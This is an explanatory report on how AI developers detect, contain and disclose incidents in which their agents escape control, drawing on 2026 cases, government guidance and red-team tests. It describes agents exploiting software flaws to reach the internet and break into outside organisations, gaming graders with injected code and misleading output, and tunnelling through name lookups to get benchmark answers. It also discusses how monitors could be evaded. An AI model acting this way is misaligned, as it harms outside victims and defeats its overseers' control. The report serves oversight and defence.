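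OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on its slowest reporting track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the cases that harm outsiders most may take the longest to reach the public. Complex cases take time to describe accurately, so this delay is defensible if victims are privately notified at once. The framework's published deadlines cover only the public reports.

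Victims may also want to delay a public announcement. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay can give a victim time to fix the flaw, but an open-ended veto would let it hide its own poor security. A developer could offer a fixed delay, such as ten days, and extend it only for a stated reason.

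### Reporting flaws to JFrog

When an AI developer's agents exploit a flaw in someone else's software, the developer has to notify the software's maker as well as the victim. The usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the details once customers can install the fix.

OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw in the package service on July 6. It later reported the flaws that agents had used to reach the internet and regain control, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked the repairs. In its public statement of July 21, OpenAI referred only to third-party software that stored packages. It named JFrog's product, Artifactory, in an update on July 28. Withholding the name gives attackers less information while a repair is under way, although OpenAI did not give this as its reason.

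Agents make this process more urgent. On July 13, they uploaded attack code for one of the flaws to the Organization 1 account, where some of their files stayed public for about another week. A stranger could have found the code before JFrog knew about the flaw. A developer that discovers such a leak should tell the software maker, which may otherwise assume it has weeks to prepare a fix.

In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies advised software makers to acknowledge vulnerability reports within two or three business days and to keep them separate from customer support. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that, a few weeks earlier, nine notification emails went unanswered after a researcher found CISA's own cloud keys in a public code repository. CISA learned of the problem on May 15, when a journalist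 asked about it. This case and the Medicare email suggest that a sender should treat a notice as delivered only when a responsible person has replied.

### Sharing between developers, and practices 8 to 10

A fault at one supplier can affect several developers. The security start-up Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Meta disclosed its case on August 5, six days after Anthropic, and Irregular traced it to the same problem in the test environment. Google confirmed on September 18, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its model had hacked three companies in May. A private warning from the first company to find such a fault could let the others check their own tests the same day. The public record does not show what private warnings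 the companies exchanged.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Technical traces such as addresses and file hashes are the easiest to share, because they reveal little about how a company trains its models. Transcripts can explain much more about an agent's behaviour, but they may contain trade secrets, a victim's data or working attack code. Lawyers may also worry that cooperation between competitors could breach competition law.

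The last three practices in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting. Under Practice 8, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even those who were not its final target, according to National Law Review. In July that group included the owners of four accounts on four outside services. Agents had used one account to relay traffic, one to store data and two only to read. Developers should also pass lessons on to suppliers and evaluators, and give victims' responders timelines and transcripts, which would have helped Hugging Face in its own investigation.

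Under practice 9, "Notify Government", developers should first meet their legal duties, including reports to CISA and the police, and then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports are meant to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because an ordinary report about a compromised server would omit this. The practice would cover many cases that the state laws miss, such as an agent's theft of weights that injures nobody, though a developer that fears lawsuits may not report them.

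Practice 10, "Share Information Publicly", calls for developers to publish details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA. This lets the developer decide when to publish. Under Practice 10, OpenAI could have defended its silence about Medicare in August by saying that it was still investigating. Practice 8 would have made that defense harder, because the company already knew which website its agent had entered.

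Outsiders also need a way to notify developers. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents (practice 2). The research group Transluce, for example, found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It reported its findings to the Canadian government on September 28 but could not confidently link the activity to OpenAI. Only a developer with records of its agents' traffic can confirm or rule out such a link, and it can't start looking until the report reaches someone who knows where those records are.

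## How detection is tested, and what outsiders can check

A developer can warn victims only about intrusions it has noticed, so customers, regulators and other companies have good reason to ask how likely it is to notice one, and how quickly. Developers publish a good deal about their tools but much less about how well those tools perform.

### The measures

Besides the false-alarm rate and dwell time, three measures describe most of what a detection system does:

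- **Coverage** is the share of machines, accounts and agent runs that the system monitors. Security teams also use the word for the share of known attack techniques that their rules can detect.
- **Time to detect** runs from a harmful action to the alert, or to the moment a person recognises what the alert means.
- **Time to contain** runs from that recognition to the point where the intruder can do no more harm.

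A company can improve some of these figures just by changing how it defines them. OpenAI's June 27 alert counts as a detection if detection time is measured up to the alert, but not if it is measured up to when the people in charge understand the problem.

Coverage figures can mislead too. Suppose sensors run on 95 per cent of machines and the rules detect 80 per cent of techniques. The system would detect 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent of intruders who picked a machine and a technique at random. An intruder who knew which machines lacked sensors could avoid detection every time.

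Coverage also depends on which records a team collects. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder points out that the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the host machine and the network. The list leaves out identity records, such as logs of the tokens and permissions an agent uses. He argues that these are valuable because the agent does not write them. OpenAI's experience supports him. Unusual calls to identity services set off the July 19 alert, and the company's new monitoring baseline includes identity systems.

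### Why a short dwell time can mislead

The best-known dwell-time figures come from companies that sell detection or incident response. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion, 26 days when an outside party such as the police told the victim, and 5 days when the attacker announced it, usually with a ransom note.

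Sophos, which also sells these services, reported a median of 2 days for 2024, down from 4 the year before. Much of the drop came from Sophos adding cases from customers whose networks it monitors. In its emergency response cases, the median was 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 days for other attacks. Both firms have an interest in showing that intrusions are common and that their customers find them quickly. Their figures also describe the companies that hired them, which may not be typical.

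Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to get paid, so they pull down the median time to discovery. Suppose ten intruders enter a group of companies. Six leave ransom notes after 5 days, the companies find two spies after 200 days, and nobody finds the other two spies. The median of the eight known cases is 5 days. It would still be 5 days if the companies took 400 days to find the two spies. The two undiscovered spies would not appear in the figures.

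Someone who steals model weights to use them has no reason to leave a ransom note, so the figures for intrusions without ransomware are a better guide for an AI developer.

### Simulated attacks

A red team is a group of testers who attack an organisation with its permission to find out whether the defenders notice and how they respond. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a roughly three-month test that the agency ran at an infrastructure operator's request. In a stricter version, which CISA also described in 2024, the testers imitate state hackers without warning the defenders and measure how long they go unnoticed. The testers then work with the defenders to fix the weaknesses.

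In August 2026, CISA published the results of two simultaneous tests. Starks reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026) that the testers got into both organisations, but only one, a provider of water and wastewater services, quickly isolated the intrusion. Its staff disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

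The other organisation provided government services, and nobody there responded to the attack. ComplianceHub, a security compliance website, quotes CISA's finding that the security team received low- and medium-severity alerts about it among thousands of false ones, many rated higher. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* adds that staff closed one real alert as false because they could not work out who owned the server. The testers eventually read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

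The water operator only partly succeeded. Its quick response forced the testers to switch to an "assume breach" test, in which they continue as though an intruder already had a foothold. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they then took full control of the network's accounts and machines at both organisations. Quickly noticing the first step of an attack doesn't show that a team would notice the later ones.

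Even the water operator's response may be too slow for some attacks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, the EDR vendor, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. At that speed, only the two-minute disconnection would have happened before the attackers used the credentials.

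Red teams test only the few routes they have time for, and they avoid damaging real systems. They have less time than a state, which can spend years on a campaign, and a human team cannot imitate hundreds of agents working at once. OpenAI plans to add continuous attacks by its own models for this reason. Small tests also leave the detection rate uncertain. If defenders detect all 20 attacks in a test, their true rate could still plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, even for attacks of the same kind.

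### Joint exercises, probes and drills

In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, the attackers tell the defenders about each step in advance. After each step, the two sides check whether a sensor recorded it, a detection rule matched it and an alert reached someone. If any of these failed, they can fix the problem and repeat the step the same afternoon. But because everyone is expecting the alert, the exercise shows little about how an analyst would handle it among hundreds of others during a weekend shift.

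An automated probe repeats a small part of such a test on a schedule. It might try to contact a forbidden address from an evaluation machine, then check that the network blocked the attempt and that an alert arrived. If the probe runs every hour, a failed sensor will go unnoticed for at most about an hour. Probes can miss routes their designers did not think of. A probe that tested only web connections would have passed in OpenAI's training environment in September 2026, because the web proxy was working and the open route was through name lookups.

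Response drills test people more than software. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident and explain whom they would call and what they would stop. MeriTalk reports that NIST may use such exercises to find gaps in how organisations handle AI incidents. In an alert of November 30, 2026, CISA urged organisations to practise their response plans regularly and to name the people authorised to contain an attack.

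To check that an alert would arrive or that a shutdown command would work, the team has to use the real controls rather than only discuss them. For example, it can start a harmless training run and trigger its automatic stop.

### Practice 4 and attacks on the monitors

Practice 4 of the October 2026 guidance, "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity", covers cases where the monitoring system itself is not sound, as ordinary tests assume it is. According to National Law Review's summary of the detection practices, developers should keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor that reads it. The Vanguard USA reports that both people and AI systems should take part in tests of the monitors.

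Developers have good reason to take this advice seriously. OpenAI reports that some of its agents tried to hide their cheating by inserting malicious code into the evaluator's container, printing misleading output or exploiting the process that shortens long transcripts. The company found that these attempts mostly targeted automated graders, but attacks on monitors can look much the same, because graders and monitors are both programs that read text an agent has written.

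A monitor needs the same protections as an endpoint sensor, including credentials that no agent can reach and an alarm that goes off if the monitor stops reporting. The guidance also recommends "canaries", which are decoys placed outside an agent's permitted area that can reveal an escape even if the main monitor fails.

Testing a monitor that reads models' reasoning is harder than testing a network rule. The usual method is to instruct a model to misbehave and count how often the monitor flags it. But a model told to break a rule may write about it differently from one that decides to do so by itself, so the monitor's detection rate may be different outside the test. If the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model, they may also share blind spots. Under the guidance, developers should cross-check facts in investigations with models from another family, and the same precaution makes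 sense for monitors.

### What RAND recommends and what developers promise

Several of RAND's urgent recommendations from 2024 concern detection. They include centralising the weights, setting up insider threat programmes, and hiring advanced outside testers who realistically imitate the relevant attackers. RAND thought most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year. SL4 is the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading state services. It also requires allowlisting of programs and limits on outbound bandwidth built into hardware, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that criticises the developers' security.

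RAND excluded planning for the aftermath of a theft from its study, so its levels are more useful for judging whether a developer could prevent or notice a theft than how well it would respond to one.

Developers make their promises mainly in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. For OpenAI, it uses the company's Preparedness Framework and its August 2026 plan, and for Anthropic, the ASL-3 protections and the 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap.

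| Developer | Security standard | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, which excludes state programmes that target the company specifically | EDR, outbound bandwidth limits and two-person approval; a roadmap of further improvements |
| OpenAI | Extra security for models at its "Critical" capability level, even during development | Notice to staff within 30 minutes; a pause if staff cannot rule out a real incident in another 30 |
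| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | Controls and detection in line with the chosen level |
| Meta | Protection against hacking and theft, as far as feasible and commercially practicable | Access to high-risk models for a small group only |
| xAI | Protection against theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | In an emergency, possible notice to police, loss of user access or a shutdown |

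OpenAI's entry is the easiest to check after an incident because it gives times in minutes, though OpenAI describes some of them as goals or expectations. Google DeepMind's levels are also fairly specific, but an outsider would need to know which level applies to each model and who decided that the company had reached it. Meta's standard leaves the most room for interpretation because Meta itself judges what is commercially practicable.

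A promise gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. A company's own report can establish more, especially when the company admits a failure, as OpenAI did about June 27. But the company still chooses what to include. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem, though only for the questions they review. The METR and Redwood Research review of the July intrusion, for example, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. CISA's two tests are stronger evidence of performance because testers attacked the organisations, although neither was an AI developer.

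The October guidance recommends that developers bring in independent auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. How much outsiders learn from these assessments will depend on whether developers publish the results.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates cover

Companies often cite two kinds of audit as evidence of good security. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. To get and keep a certificate, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls, justify the ones it leaves out and pass regular audits.

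Both audits can reveal serious weaknesses, such as accounts that stay open after employees leave. But the company chooses which systems each audit covers, so a certificate for a chatbot sold to businesses may not cover the cluster where the company trains its next model. Neither standard was designed to measure how long a skilled intruder could go unnoticed.

ComplianceHub uses CISA's failed test to show that an audit can confirm a monitoring process exists without checking whether it catches anyone. SOC 2's criteria require a company to monitor for anomalies, evaluate them and respond to incidents. The government services organisation collected logs and had a monitoring process, so an auditor who sampled its tickets and settings could have passed the control. The argument is convincing, though hypothetical, because ComplianceHub does not claim that an auditor did pass the organisation.

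### OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring

OpenAI says its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged staff "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach. The company is judging a new detector by a past attack, which is a useful minimum test because a monitor that misses a known case is unlikely to help much with a new one.

The claim does not establish how much harm the page would have prevented. Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on July 11. A page exactly one day before that would have come about 52 hours after they regained internet access and 20 hours after they first ran code in another organisation's workload, on servers hosted by the cloud company Modal. The monitor might have flagged something much earlier, but OpenAI has not said which action would have set it off.

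The test was also easy for the monitor because OpenAI had already studied this attack. The result means little without the number of false pages over the same weeks, since a monitor that paged staff about every hacking evaluation would also have caught the July agents but would have been unusable. A stronger test would freeze the monitor's settings beforehand, run it on incidents its designers had not seen, and count both detections and false pages.

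The agents' deception was also unusually easy to spot from their reasoning. OpenAI says they were "highly explicit" there about their attempts to deceive the graders. A later model that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

A page only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule is meant to ensure that someone does. In September, the company got an unplanned test of both the monitor and the rule.

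### The incident of September 20, 2026

The September incident began with a search task in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the agent's model as an internal research model.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the incident, based on OpenAI's report. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then tried to contact a public chatbot. The web proxy blocked it, but the environment's name-lookup service could still reach the internet, and the agent used that service to pass questions to the chatbot. After a successful test, it sent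 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about ways to get wider web access.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

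| | July 2026 | September 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about detection | The company's later test on a known attack | A live alert |
| Timing of the alert | More than a day before the Hugging Face breach, by OpenAI's estimate | Within 15 minutes of the breach |
| Action after the alert | Not part of the test | Automatic stop failed; manual stop about 2.5 hours after acknowledgement |

The live alert is better evidence for OpenAI's monitoring than the retrospective test, because nobody had prepared the monitor for this incident. It is still a single success, and an escape that the monitor missed might never have become public. The response to the alert was weaker than the detection. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. Staff may have waited because they expected the software to stop the run, which is a known danger of partial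 automation. Regular tests of the automatic stop could have found the fault before the incident.

OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. The safety case also depended on someone stopping the run quickly, which detection alone did not achieve.

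The company has since added blocking controls at two independent layers and restricted name lookups. It abandoned training that model, even though the training system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. Neither condition explicitly covers the automatic stop, though red-teaming could include it. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stressed transparency and a continuing review of agents' internet access during training.

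The pause was a much stronger reaction than OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations in early July, and the harm in September was far smaller.

### Would these defences stop a capable state?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier developers are roughly at RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. The essay cites three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An unauthorised group reportedly reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, a misconfigured website system revealed information about the model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. The essay argues that if such errors are possible, a state with far more time and skill should find a way in.

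The SL3 estimate is the essay's own judgement, and the essay cites no independent test of any developer. The three lapses involved a supplier's access and mistakes in publishing, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems that hold model weights would withstand an attack by a state. According to the essay, Anthropic also has some measures that meet or come close to SL4, such as bandwidth limits that work through the network rather than the hardware.

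RAND's evidence strengthens the critics' conclusion. In 2024 it expected that the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take about five years to develop and put in place. Verma (2026) makes a related point in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI agents can do. The July intrusion did not lead to a page at Hugging Face even though it was noisy, and a patient state intruder would leave far fewer signs.

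Developers concede much of this criticism. Anthropic does not claim to stop states that target it specifically, and its roadmap describes the improvements it wants to make over roughly the next year. OpenAI wrote after July that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Both mainly reply that they are adding layers of protection over time, so they and their critics disagree largely about speed.

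That disagreement is partly about the burden of security. The essay itself warns that proposals which ignore the burden on staff will lead to inertia, and it suggests starting with the riskiest models that companies use internally, such as those without safety training. RAND also notes that people still disagree about which models need this much protection. Applying SL5 to every model would slow a developer's research, even though some of the models are hardly worth stealing.

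An unannounced test by people who imitate state hackers would be better evidence than either side now offers. CISA runs red-team assessments for critical infrastructure operators on request, and RAND advised developers in 2024 to hire outside testers of similar skill. A developer could publish how long detection and containment each took without revealing how the testers got in.
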